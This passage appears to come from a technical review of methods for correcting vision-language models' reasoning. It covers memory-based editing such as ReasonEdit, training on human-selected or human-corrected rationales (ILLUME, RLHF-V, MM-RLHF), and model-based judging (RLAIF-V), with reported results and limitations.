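Finally, the model may be unable to act on a correct rationale. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, and in DeepThinkVLA, the robot policy from the experiments with swapped object names. In one scene, Alpamayo reasoned that it could accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed down towards the stop line.

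The larger tests replaced the person with a program that predicts when a reasoning chain is heading for an error and steers the choice of words. In the driving model, the share of correct chains rose from 75.9 to 90.0 percent, and collisions in the most difficult scenes fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. In DeepThinkVLA, the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, but the task success rate barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 percent.

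The reason seems to be that DeepThinkVLA's movements depend little on its reasoning. When its reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release an object, the gripper moved that way in the next few actions only 9 percent of the time. In a test of 100 episodes, the model succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish instead of reasoning and 91 with no reasoning at all, but none of these differences is statistically reliable.

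The correct chains that Trinh and colleagues inserted did help the same policy, but in that experiment the real goal appeared only in the chain. Here the instruction was right, and the corrections concerned things the policy could also get from its cameras. A user who changes "holding the pot" to "not yet holding the pot" may therefore correct the rationale without changing what the robot does.

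## Storing a correction so that it applies to later images

A correction made in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. *MedExpMem* (2026) describes the same problem in medical vision-language models, which start every diagnosis without access to earlier ones. Retraining could preserve lessons from earlier diagnoses, but the paper calls it impractical in hospitals because of privacy, computing costs and the risk that new training erases old abilities.

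Model editing avoids retraining, but its three aims conflict: fixing the corrected case, fixing similar cases and leaving unrelated ones unchanged. A system that applies the umbrella correction only to the original photograph leaves other cases unchanged, but it doesn't improve on new pictures. If it applies the correction to every street scene, it will be wrong about the next one that shows heavy rain.

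### Memories of corrections in text-only systems

The simplest way to keep a correction is to save it as a sentence and add it to the prompt when a related question comes up. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) did this with users' feedback. *Learning to Repair* (2021) instead passed the retrieved feedback to a second model, which repaired the first model's output.

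*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that answers science questions with a short argument whose premises the user can reject or add to. In one example, TeachMe concluded that a magnet can attract a penny. The user replied that pennies are made of copper and that magnets do not attract copper. When a later question asked about a copper pan, the system retrieved the statement that magnets do not attract copper and answered correctly.

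Eight people from the researchers' organisation each corrected five questions, which took them 19 minutes on average. The system's accuracy on 26 related questions then rose from 38 to 55 percent. Of the 208 answers across all eight sessions, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In a larger test, a simulated user supplied one fact for each question the system got wrong, about 30 percent of 4,957 questions. These roughly 1,500 corrections raised accuracy on 500 other questions modestly, from 72.6 to 77.0 percent.

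The main obstacle was finding the right fact in memory. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 cases where the memory did not help, and in 27 of them the relevant fact was stored but the search missed it. The search compared words. This would work even less well for questions about images, because "Is it raining?" contains the same words whatever the photograph shows.

### What ReasonEdit stores

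Qiu and colleagues' method, ReasonEdit, extends this kind of memory to vision-language models. Each edit consists of an image i, a question t about it, the right answer y⁺, and a list r⁺ of factual statements from the user that lead to that answer. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and saves the edit in a codebook, which is a list of keys, each with a stored sentence attached. Each key is a vector computed from an image and a text together.

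For the drying street, the user might give the answer "no" and three statements. The codebook would then contain entries like these:

| Key computed from | Stored sentence |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph and "Is it raining?" | The answer to "Is it raining?" about the image is no. |
| A crop showing an umbrella and the first statement | The umbrellas are closed. |
| A crop showing the asphalt and the second statement | The street is drying in patches. |
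| A crop showing people with umbrellas and the third statement | People close their umbrellas when the rain stops. |

The method uses crops because a statement often concerns a small part of a picture, and a vector for the whole street would contain little about the umbrellas. If users don't supply the crops, a program cuts the image into patches of several sizes and asks the vision-language model whether each one shows what the statement describes. The program discards the patches for which "no" is more probable than "yes", then scores the rest by the probability the model assigns to the statement as a description of the patch. It keeps the highest-scoring patch overall and the highest-scoring of the smallest patches. The umbrella edit could produce up to seven entries, one for the answer and two for each statement.

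This step depends on how well the model recognizes what an image shows. If the model mistook closed umbrellas for open ones, it may also answer "no" when asked whether a patch shows closed umbrellas, and the program could discard the patch it needs. A user who crops the umbrella by hand avoids this. The program also looks for a matching patch when the correction is general knowledge, such as that people close their umbrellas when the rain stops, even though no part of a photograph shows this.

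When a new key is nearly the same as an old one, the program averages the two keys and keeps the sentences from both. This reduced storage by about a fifth, to 24–28 kilobytes per edit.

### Finding the right entry

When a new image and question arrive, the system computes a key vector for them and looks for stored keys nearby. Whether it finds the right ones depends on which images and questions have similar keys.

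Vectors from the part of the model that processes images tend to group entries by image. A question about the colour of a bus in the drying street would be close to the umbrella entry because both use the same photograph, while "Is it raining?" asked about a similar street might be too far from it. Vectors from the language part tend to group entries by question. They would place "Is it raining?" about a downpour next to "Is it raining?" about the drying street, and the system would retrieve the wrong answer.

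ReasonEdit joins two vectors end to end to balance these tendencies. The first, v, comes from a layer of the image encoder, and the second, s, comes from a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. A weight w sets how much the text counts. The squared distance between two keys is then

|v − v′|² + w²|s − s′|²,

so two entries are close only if both their images and their texts are close.

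To choose the layer and the weight, Qiu and colleagues borrowed a measure from network science called modularity. They treated each image-text pair as a node in a network and connected the nodes by links whose strength Aᵤᵥ reflects how close the vectors are. For a given way of sorting the nodes into groups, modularity is

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵤᵥ − aᵤaᵥ/2m),

where the sum runs over pairs of nodes in the same group, aᵤ is the total strength of node u's links and m is the total strength of all links. Q is high when nodes in the same group are more strongly linked than chance would predict. Sorting by image gives one value of Q, and sorting by text gives another. The researchers picked the layer that best grouped pairs with both similar images and similar texts. They then set w to maximise the harmonic mean of the image and text values, which is low if either value is low.

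A poor choice of layer lowers accuracy even on the questions that users corrected. When the researchers picked the layer that grouped pairs best by text alone, accuracy on these questions fell from 98–100 percent to 51–76 percent, depending on the model.

After computing the new key, the system finds the nearest stored key and checks whether its distance is within a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that only 1 percent of the distances between pairs of stored keys are smaller. If the nearest key is farther away than this, the prompt stays as it was. Otherwise, the system puts the sentences stored with the five nearest keys before the question, even if the other four are beyond the cutoff.

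Suppose the user now asks "Is it still raining?" about a street in another city where people are carrying closed umbrellas. The new key should be close to the old ones, and the model would receive the stored statements that the umbrellas are closed, that people close them when the rain stops, and that the answer to the earlier question was no, all of which help. If the photograph instead shows a downpour with every umbrella open, the system should retrieve nothing. But if the street and the question are similar enough to pass the cutoff, the model will receive "The umbrellas are closed" with nothing to indicate that the sentence describes a different photograph.

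### How far the corrections carried

The researchers tested ReasonEdit on four models, using questions that each model had answered incorrectly. Each model had between 5,188 and 7,197 errors from A-OKVQA and between 700 and 857 from FVQA, a smaller collection of questions that also require outside facts. The researchers compared ReasonEdit with five other editors, two of which, IKE and GRACE, also work by retrieval. IKE adds stored facts to the prompt, and GRACE keeps a codebook whose entries alter the model's internal processing when an input is close to a past error.

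The table gives the range of scores across the four models on A-OKVQA. The last row shows how many previously right answers to unrelated questions stayed right.

| Test | Unedited | IKE | GRACE | ReasonEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected question | 0% | 95–99% | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| The same question, reworded | 12–14% | 86–92% | 73–86% | 90–97% |
| A similar image | 10–15% | 95–98% | 83–89% | 96–98% |
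| A new scene with the facts the model had missed | 33–48% | 75–85% | 62–71% | 95–99% |
| New questions about the user's facts | 58–63% | 57–67% | 58–63% | 77–86% |
| Unrelated answers kept | 100% | 48–56% | 87–99% | 85–91% |

All three editors fix the model's answer to the corrected question, but ReasonEdit does better than the other two on tests that depend on the user's reasons. For questions about the user's facts, its gain over the unedited models was smaller on FVQA (7 to 11 points) than on A-OKVQA (19 to 23 points).

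Part of ReasonEdit's advantage comes from having the reasons. When IKE was given the same human statements, its score on questions about the facts rose by 9 to 14 points on A-OKVQA. ReasonEdit still scored 8 to 11 points higher than that, and its crops and balanced keys may be why.

On the two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, GRACE left 98 to 99 percent of unrelated answers unchanged on both datasets, while ReasonEdit left 85 to 91 percent unchanged. On the two Qwen3-VL models, ReasonEdit did as well or slightly better. But GRACE may preserve unrelated answers because it seldom changes any answers. In separate tests, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *CRANE*) found that GRACE gave the edited answer 91.2 percent of the time when the question was identical, 0.2 percent when it was reworded and 0.3 percent with a different photograph of the same subject. GRACE generalised far better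 in the ReasonEdit tests, probably because the two groups set it up and scored it differently.

Losing 9 to 15 percent of right answers on A-OKVQA could cancel out the benefit of storing corrections. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 new questions right. If it kept 91 percent of those, it would lose about 7, and stored corrections would have to fix more than a third of the 20 wrong answers to break even. The loss in practice is probably smaller, because half of the unrelated questions in the test were chosen for their resemblance to corrected ones. It was sensible to include them, since Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, found that tests with random or dissimilar inputs overstate success, because an edited model can respond to a familiar question while ignoring the picture.

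The other three editors, which change the model's parameters, did much worse. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 37 to 59 percent of the corrected A-OKVQA questions correctly and did worse than unedited models on questions about the facts. The damage also grew with more edits, whereas ReasonEdit remained stable over more than 5,000. Edits can also remain stable without retrieval. *DSCA* (Das and Jena, 2026) reports 98 percent success on single edits and over 95 percent after 1,000 edits, using a method that keeps edited concepts apart inside the model. The method does not use people's reasons.

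### Whether the answer or the reasons did the work

In the most informative experiment, the researchers stored only answers or only reasons. They also put each kind of entry directly into the prompt to measure the best result that perfect retrieval could achieve. The ranges again cover the four models, and the last row comes from the complete system.

| Text the model received | Corrected question | New scene, same facts | Questions about the facts |
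|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, placed in the prompt | 100% | 70–79% | 61–67% |
| Answer, retrieved | 98–99% | 67–75% | 59–65% |
| Reasons, placed in the prompt | 77–85% | 80–89% | 89–94% |
| Reasons, retrieved | 76–81% | 78–82% | 83–87% |
| Answer and reasons, retrieved | 98–100% | 95–98% | 80–87% |

Storing the answer works better for a user who only wants the corrected question to come out right. Even with the human reasons in their input, the models got 15 to 23 percent of these questions wrong. But storing the answer helped little with questions about the underlying facts. On those, models with the stored answer scored about the same as unedited models had on A-OKVQA, while models with the reasons scored more than 20 points higher.

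This is the best evidence so far that a person's reasons can be worth keeping, but the tests may overstate how useful those reasons are in practice. GPT-4o wrote the questions about the facts from the user's own statements, and was told to make them answerable from those facts alone. When the system retrieves the right statement, such as "The umbrellas are closed" for a question about closed umbrellas, the model can therefore read the answer in it.

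The reasons can also contain the answer to the original question. One example asks what material a stick on a woman's shoulder is made of, and the answer is bamboo. Two of the four human statements mention bamboo, including one that describes it as firm and flexible. Some of the 77 to 85 percent may come from copying such words.

The tests with new scenes have a related weakness. They repeat the original question and keep the original answer, so the stored sentence "The answer to this question is no" is right by design. Still, models given only the answer applied it to the new scene less often than models also given the reasons. The reasons may have helped them recognise the old case as relevant, or the extra text may just have made the old answer more persuasive. A fairer test would keep the question and the kind of scene but change a fact so that the answer is different, as in the downpour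 example.

No users took part in the experiments. The statements came from human rationales in the datasets, not from people responding to a model's mistake. Image generators produced the similar images and new scenes from descriptions that included the relevant facts, and a vision-language model checked that the facts were visible. TeachMe's gain from 38 to 55 percent looks small next to these scores, but real people supplied its corrections, and people had written its test questions independently of those corrections.

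### What a false correction would do

Users sometimes store statements that are wrong. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of noise by adding random, irrelevant sentences to the human statements or replacing up to half of the statements with them. Adding sentences made little difference, but replacing statements lowered scores on questions about the facts, for example from 87 to 77 percent for InstructBLIP. The researchers attribute this drop to the missing facts.

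Irrelevant sentences are mild noise, though. Their keys will mostly lie far from any real question, so the system should seldom retrieve them, and models can usually ignore them if it does. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) added different kinds of text to questions about images and warned the models that the text might be wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79.5 percent without extra text, 79.4 percent with unrelated Wikipedia passages, and 28.7 percent with a relevant but false description. A confident false reason from a user would resemble the false description, because its key would be close to the questions it could cause the model to answer wrongly.

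Claude Sonnet's accuracy in the same test did not fall, and GPT-4o's fell only from 78.4 to 70.8 percent. But the weakness is common. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that the performance of 11 vision-language models dropped by an average of 48.2 percent after one round of misleading persuasion. Training can reduce the weakness considerably. After Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant text, its accuracy with false text rose to 71.3 percent.

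Checking a statement against an image seems particularly hard for models. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted false statements into models' reasoning and gave them either the image or an equivalent written description to check against. On questions about everyday scenes, nine of ten models recovered from the false statements significantly more often with the description, by 35.5 percentage points on average. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 95 percent of the time with the description and 40 percent with the image. ReasonEdit puts its sentences in the prompt, not in the model's own reasoning, so these figures may not apply to it exactly.

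Models also accept mistaken corrections from users within a conversation, but the harm ends there. A stored mistake returns whenever a similar image and question arrive, possibly for a different user who never sees where it came from. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected contradictions to build up in a large memory, because users disagree, change their minds or have different situations in mind. ReasonEdit's merging step would not resolve these contradictions. If two users attached opposite statements to nearly identical keys, it would keep both and give them to the model. The entries are readable, though, so a person could find and delete a bad one.

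### When the model writes its answer freely

In the ReasonEdit experiments, the researchers gave each model four possible answers and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability, rather than scoring text it wrote. This avoids disputes about wording, but it doesn't show whether the model would reach the same answer after writing out its reasoning, or whether its new rationale would be better. The model could give the corrected answer and still repeat the old remark about open umbrellas. Qiu and colleagues list correcting errors in a model's own reasoning chains as future work.

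Huang and colleagues let edited models write freely and had another model check whether both the answer and the reasoning used the edited fact. Some editing methods scored close to zero when the model had to reason for itself, even though they scored almost 100 percent on a standard measure that supplies the target answer and checks how well the model predicts it. The test set, ReasonEdit-Bench, is unrelated to the ReasonEdit method.

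The damage was worst for editing methods that change the model's parameters. After fine-tuning, Vision-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, stopped using its usual format entirely, and more than a quarter of its outputs were repetitive or garbled. Such an edit might correct one answer but ruin the written reasoning that a user needs to find the next mistake.

Adding the fact to the prompt, as ReasonEdit does, left the format mostly intact, but newer models often rejected the fact. In tests with a new photograph of the same subject, LLaVA-1.5 accepted facts that contradicted the image in 92.3 percent of cases, Vision-R1 in 10.8 percent and Qwen2.5-VL in 6.1 percent. In one example, the edit labelled a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university as an Oxford college. The model recognised the library in its reasoning and rejected the edit.

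The benchmark counts that as a failure, but a user would want the model to reject a false label. The result is still a concern, because a model that has misread the picture may reject a correct stored sentence in the same way. The experiment used invented facts, so it can't show how often that would happen.

The researchers' own system, CRANE, retrieves stored facts and trains the model to follow them even when they contradict the image. The model used the edited fact in 96.9 percent of the conflicting cases. This would help a user whose correction is right, but the model would almost always follow a wrong correction too. Stored facts also left the model's responses to unrelated image questions unaffected only 68.1 percent of the time, or 75.4 percent with a stricter retrieval threshold.

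### Storing the condition with the correction

Another approach is to store a correction as a rule that states when it applies. *CorrMem* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026) does this for a system that outlines pedestrians in street photographs according to detailed instructions, such as including an umbrella a person is carrying but excluding reflections in shop windows. When one part of the system finds and repairs a mistake, another turns the repair into a general rule that names a visible cue and what to do about it. The system then stores the rule with a vector representing the part of the image where the mistake occurred.

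For a new photograph, the system compares each small patch with the stored vectors and retrieves up to three rules. A reflection in one corner can therefore trigger the right rule even if the rest of the street looks different. ReasonEdit instead computes a single key for the whole new image and its question. The system prompts the model to apply a rule only if the cue is present. With this memory, the system needed 2.6 times fewer rounds of correction on one dataset and 1.9 times fewer on another, and its final outlines were more accurate.

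The format used by Vats and colleagues suggests a better way to word a stored correction, although they used no human feedback and their task was outlining pedestrians, not answering questions. "The umbrellas are closed" applies to only one of the photographs. "If people are carrying closed umbrellas on a wet street, the rain has probably stopped" can go into the prompt for either, because its condition is not met in the downpour. The model still has to detect whether the umbrellas are closed, which it originally got wrong.

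## Training the model on users' judgements of its rationales

Training on users' judgements could in principle improve a model's ability to recognise that an umbrella is closed, because it changes the model's parameters. A stored sentence can supply the fact that people close their umbrellas when the rain stops, but it doesn't improve that recognition. The effects of training also carry over to later images without a memory search, though nobody can read or delete an individual correction afterwards.

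ILLUME, a method by Brack and colleagues, trains a model on whichever of its own rationales a person has approved. It is closely related to explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations as well as its labels.

### Sampling, selecting and tuning

Each round of ILLUME starts from images with questions and correct answers. For each one, the model writes up to 25 rationales. They differ because of the temperature T, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. If lᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of choosing that token is

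e^(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(lⱼ/T).

ILLUME samples five rationales at each of five temperatures between 0.01 and 0.9. The model nearly always picks the top-scoring token at a low temperature, and picks other tokens more often as the temperature rises. Most of the rationales are unusable, and the researchers call the unfiltered batch "jabber".

In ILLUME, a person marks each sampled rationale as fitting or not, and the model trains on the fitting ones. Training adjusts only the adapters, small layers inserted throughout the part of the model that generates text. The part that processes the image stays the same, so ILLUME can change what the model writes about its visual tokens but not the tokens themselves. The next round samples new rationales from the improved model, which may now produce a fitting one for an image where it failed before.

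The training loss is

L(X, θ) = L_vqa(Xᴬ, Xᴱ, θ) + b · L_exp(Xᴱ, θ).

Here θ stands for the adapter parameters, Xᴱ for the examples with a selected rationale, and Xᴬ for further examples that have only a question and an answer. L_vqa is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability, and L_exp is high when it gives the selected rationales a low probability. The factor b is the number of examples in Xᴬ divided by the number in Xᴱ, which was about 10. Without this factor, the few rationales would have had little influence on training compared with the many answers.

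### Scoring by shared words

In the main experiments, a simulated user judged the rationales instead of a person. It marked a rationale as fitting if its ROUGE-L score against the human rationale in the dataset was at least 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions, roughly as a harmonic mean.

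One photograph in the paper shows a man enjoying himself, and the human rationale is "he has a smile on his face". The model's rationale, "he is smiling", means the same but shares only the word "he", which is one of its three words and one of the human rationale's seven. This overlap gives a score of 0.2, so the simulated user rejects the model's rationale. For a picture of a giraffe, the human rationale is "they are tall and have spots". "They are standing and eating" scores 0.5 and "it has a long neck" scores 0, although only the long neck is a reason to think the animal is a giraffe.

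A false rationale can also score high enough to count as fitting. If the human rationale for the drying street were "the umbrellas are closed", then "the umbrellas are open" would share three of its four words and score 0.75.

Brack and colleagues report most of their results with several such measures, including CIDEr, which compares sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. For example, "police banner" would count for more than "there is a". CIDEr scores are not percentages and can exceed 100. They still depend on wording, and Brack and colleagues cite research in which such measures did not correlate significantly with human ratings. They consider the measures good enough to detect poor text and to test a method, but not to rank two decent models.

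### Three datasets, three outcomes

These experiments used MAGMA, which builds on a GPT-type language model. Two other candidate models mostly repeated the answer when asked for a reason (in 63 and 89 percent of cases on VQA-X), so users would have had little to choose from.

The table gives CIDEr scores on test data. ACT-X is a dataset in which people explain how they can tell what someone in a photograph is doing.

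| Dataset | Selected rationales in the last round | ILLUME | Same number of human rationales | All human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 3,541 (12.0% of the human set) | 60.2 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| ACT-X | 2,387 (18.9% of the human set) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.0 |

On VQA-X, the scores stopped rising after eight rounds. The model scored slightly higher when trained on its own selected rationales than on the same number of human ones, but well below its score with the whole human set. On ACT-X, it started with only 88 usable rationales for 12,607 examples, and after nine rounds it still scored far below its result with human rationales.

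Removing the answer-only examples from training cut the model's score after two rounds on ACT-X from 43.7 to 25.4. When trained on rationales alone, with no answers, the model scored 14.8, below the untrained model's 17.1.

The method failed on CLEVR-X, a set of logic questions about computer-generated scenes. ROUGE-L fell from 59.4 to 33.0 after one round and 29.6 after two. The number of rationales usable for training halved between rounds because the model had become worse at writing them. Brack and colleagues attribute the failure to language models' inability to infer logical rules from a few examples. The same model reached a ROUGE-L of 97 after training on all the explanations in CLEVR-X, so it could at least learn to produce such text from enough examples.

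An experiment in the paper's appendix makes the VQA-X result look less impressive. The researchers used the 1,207 examples for which the model had produced a fitting rationale in the first round. Training on the model's own rationales for these examples gave a CIDEr score of 48.9 on validation data, and training on human rationales for the same examples gave 50.7. But training on human rationales for 1,207 randomly chosen examples gave 64.5, almost as high as the 65.2 that ILLUME reached on the same validation data after eight rounds. Limiting training to examples that the model could already explain therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, whereas replacing the human rationales with the model's own lowered it by less than 2.

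### Judgements by people

The researchers also tried ILLUME with human feedback. They used photographs that people had rated as immoral, 208 for training and 66 for testing. The prompt contained a question about whether the content was immoral, the answer "yes", and the word "because", after which the model generated an explanation. The researchers rated these explanations from 1 (excellent) to 5 (unusable) and trained the model on those rated 1 or 2.

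The share of test images with a fitting rationale rose from 13.6 percent (9 images) to 63.6 percent after one round and 66.7 percent after two. It reached 77.3 percent (51 images) when the researchers started again from the original model and trained it on everything they had selected so far. These percentages appear to count each image by its best-rated rationale, so a user who saw only one rationale per image might be less satisfied.

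This is better evidence than the word-overlap scores because people judged the meaning of the text. It also shows that a person's choices can have a large effect with only a few hundred images. But on a dataset the size of VQA-X, with 25 rationales for each of 29,459 examples, a person would have to read more than 700,000 rationales in the first round.

In ILLUME, the user can select rationales but not rewrite them. If all 25 rationales for the drying street mention open umbrellas, the user has none to approve, so the example drops out and the model learns nothing about its mistake. Sampling more rationales may not help. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model sometimes gave the same wrong response to a hard multiple-choice question in all eight attempts.

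ILLUME also always received the correct answer, so its results concern only the quality of its rationales. In the experiment on immoral images, the correct answer was always "yes". A model trained this way learns to produce rationales for the answer it is given, and it might produce equally fluent ones for a wrong answer.

### Rewriting the false parts

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators directly correct a model called Muffin's responses to about 1,400 prompts. Many of the responses were detailed descriptions of images. The annotators replaced every segment that the image contradicted. Corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers.

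The usual alternative is to have people rank whole responses. Suppose one description of the drying street says that the umbrellas are open, and another says that they are closed but invents a dog. An annotator may not know which to prefer, and a ranking doesn't tell the model which words were wrong. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected text as

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ,

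where Yₚ is the quality that people care about, Yₛ is a superficial pattern that happens to go with it (such as a favourite word), and Yₙ is random variation in phrasing. With two separate responses, the model has to work out which differences matter. When the second text is a corrected copy of the first, nearly all the difference is Yₚ.

The training builds on direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred texts more probable and rejected texts less so. Let y_w be the corrected text, y_l the original and x the image and prompt. The loss is

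L = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), with r(y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the corrected text gains probability relative to the original.

In the standard method, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens, so a single changed word has little influence in a long text. RLHF-V gives the corrected segments more weight:

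log π(y | x) = (1/N) [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens)].

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ was 5. If a user changes "open" to "closed" in "The street is wet and the umbrellas are open", and each word is one token, the corrected word carries 5/13 of the weight, or 38 percent. It would carry a ninth if all tokens counted equally.

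### How much the corrections contributed

RLHF-V combined the corrections with other changes, including additional training on VQAv2, a large set of questions with short human answers. The table shows the two steps separately. It gives the percentage of responses, out of 146, in which human annotators found at least one false statement of each kind.

| Kind of false statement | Muffin | After VQAv2 only | After VQAv2 and corrections |
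|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

The 34.8 percent reduction in hallucination rate given in the summary of the RLHF-V paper applies only to objects. For false statements of any kind, the reduction was 26 percent, and half of it came from VQAv2. But the corrections account for the whole improvement on objects and positions. Giving corrected segments extra weight mattered less. Ordinary direct preference optimization on the same data left 57.5 percent of responses with a false statement, a difference of about three responses from the weighted version.

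These are good results for 1,400 examples and less than an hour of training on eight graphics processors. Yu and colleagues also found that training on 200 corrected responses reduced false statements about as much as training on 2,000 rankings from another project. But the rankings were of different responses, so the form of the feedback may not explain the whole advantage.

The corrections also weakened associations like the one that could make a model predict rain wherever there are umbrellas. Many models mention common objects more often in scenes where they are likely, even when they are absent. For ten common objects in each of four types of scene, the rate of false mentions was higher in the matching scene by an average of 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V, the model trained on the corrections.

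Accuracy on VQAv2 was 80.0 percent both with and without the corrections. Like ILLUME, RLHF-V improved the text around the model's answers but showed no sign of improving the answers themselves. On another test, in which GPT-4 graded responses, Muffin's score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6. The annotators corrected statements that did not match the image, but did not check whether a true statement supported a conclusion, so this feedback addresses errors of perception but not of inference.

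### Learning from people's reasons

Zhang and colleagues collected human feedback on a much larger scale. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored and ranked several models' responses to about 30,000 prompts and wrote down their reasons. Their rankings produced 120,000 ranked pairs. The annotators wrote a correct response themselves when all the responses to a prompt were equally poor, a case in which ILLUME's user has nothing to select.

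The researchers used the users' reasons, which are written critiques of responses, to train a reward model, which scores other models' output during training. The reward model learned to write a critique and then base a score on it. The researchers tested it on 170 pairs of responses and counted the prompts for which it ranked every pair correctly.

| What the reward model had | Prompts ranked entirely correctly |
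|---|---|
| Rankings only | 50% |
| Rankings and the annotators' reasons | 57% |
| Rankings and the reasons, expanded by GPT-4o | 67% |
| The same, with a human critique of each test response | 87% |

People's reasons therefore added useful information to their rankings, and added more after GPT-4o expanded brief notes into full critiques. The last row resembles the earlier finding that models correct far more errors with human critiques than with their own. However, a critique of the test response may reveal which response the person preferred.

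Zhang and colleagues then trained several models on the ranked pairs, using the reward model to give clearer preferences more weight. The largest, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, improved most in safety, where its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2 to 13.9 percent. It also improved at conversation, with its win rate against other models in one test rising from 15.2 to 37.2 percent. Visual reasoning improved little. Accuracy rose from 59.1 to 61.6 percent on one set of mathematics problems with figures and fell from 81.4 to 81.2 percent on science diagrams. The researchers say that training still underuses the scores for separate qualities and the reasons for the rankings, so the experiment does not show how much a model could learn from them directly.

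Newer reward models soon outperformed this one. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that it scored 50.2 percent on a standard test, compared with 73.0 percent for another model of the same size.

### People who correct or write reasoning steps

The corrections most like a user's rewrite of a reasoning chain have mainly been used to test models. For *MagiC* (2025), annotators marked each step of a chain as right or wrong and rewrote the wrong ones. The benchmark then inserts a wrong step into a model's response and measures how often the model makes the human correction as it continues. *VisualPRM* (2025) uses human labels for each step to test models that judge reasoning, and *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) tests such models with wrong answers and their corrected versions. In principle, RLHF-V's loss could be used to train models on such pairs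 of wrong and corrected text.

Other projects have people supply reasoning for training from the start. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 12,000 medical images with reasoning steps and boxes around the regions each step refers to. They report that training on these annotations made models' reasoning easier to interpret and tied it more closely to the image. Because the experts were not responding to a model's mistakes, much of their work may have covered things the model already gets right.

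Human reasoning can also be poor training material. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model, found three common faults in existing collections of driving rationales. Some rationales never named a specific action, and others listed scene features irrelevant to the decision. Others cited events that had not happened yet, because the labelling process showed the whole video. The VQA-X annotators had similar hindsight, since they knew the answer before they explained it.

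The Alpamayo-R1 team therefore restricted what a rationale could contain. The labeller, a person or a program, picks the car's next action from a fixed list of actions such as yielding or changing lanes. The labeller may name only causes that directly influenced this decision and were already visible when the car made it. The rationale is a sentence that combines the action and its causes. These rules remove much of the freedom of an ordinary rationale, but they make it harder to write one that sounds reasonable and explains nothing.

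### Models in place of the human judge

Human feedback is slow to collect. In the MM-RLHF project, annotating a single question that called for a long response took more than eight minutes on average. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team as RLHF-V, replaced the annotators with a model. A vision-language model judges each claim in a response separately by answering a yes/no question from the image, as in the visual fidelity check described earlier. The response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7 percent of the resulting preferences, compared with 66.7 percent when the same model scored whole responses.

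The researchers compared training LLaVA-1.5 on the model's judgements with training it on the human corrections from RLHF-V, using the same prompts. After training on the human corrections, 28.5 percent of its image descriptions mentioned an object that was not there, compared with 10.1 percent after training on the model's judgements.

The model was not necessarily a better judge than the annotators. They had corrected text by other models, whose mistakes had little in common with LLaVA-1.5's, while RLAIF-V used judgements of responses that LLaVA-1.5 had just written. Yu and colleagues suspect that human wording also introduced superficial patterns that made learning harder. Adding the human corrections to RLAIF-V's data reduced invented objects further, so the corrections contained something that the model's judgements lacked. The comparison suggests that corrections improve a model more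 when they are made to its own current output.

Using models in place of people also makes larger datasets possible. *MMFineReason* (2026) contains reasoning by a large Qwen model for 2.3 million examples, far more than people could write or check. In *From Stages to States* (2026), one model writes the reasoning and another scores it for qualities such as agreement with the image, because annotating 10,000 examples by hand would have taken too much effort. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge trained without human labels that has 11 billion parameters and competes with much larger models.

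Some of these shortcuts judge a reason by the answers it leads to, without checking the reason itself. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) replaces human labels for reasoning steps with a mix of GPT-4o's judgements and sampling. In sampling, a model continues from a step 16 times, and the outcomes determine whether the step counts as correct. On the drying street, "nobody has an umbrella" would lead to the correct answer, "no", nearly every time, so sampling would count this process error as correct even though anyone looking at the photograph would reject it.

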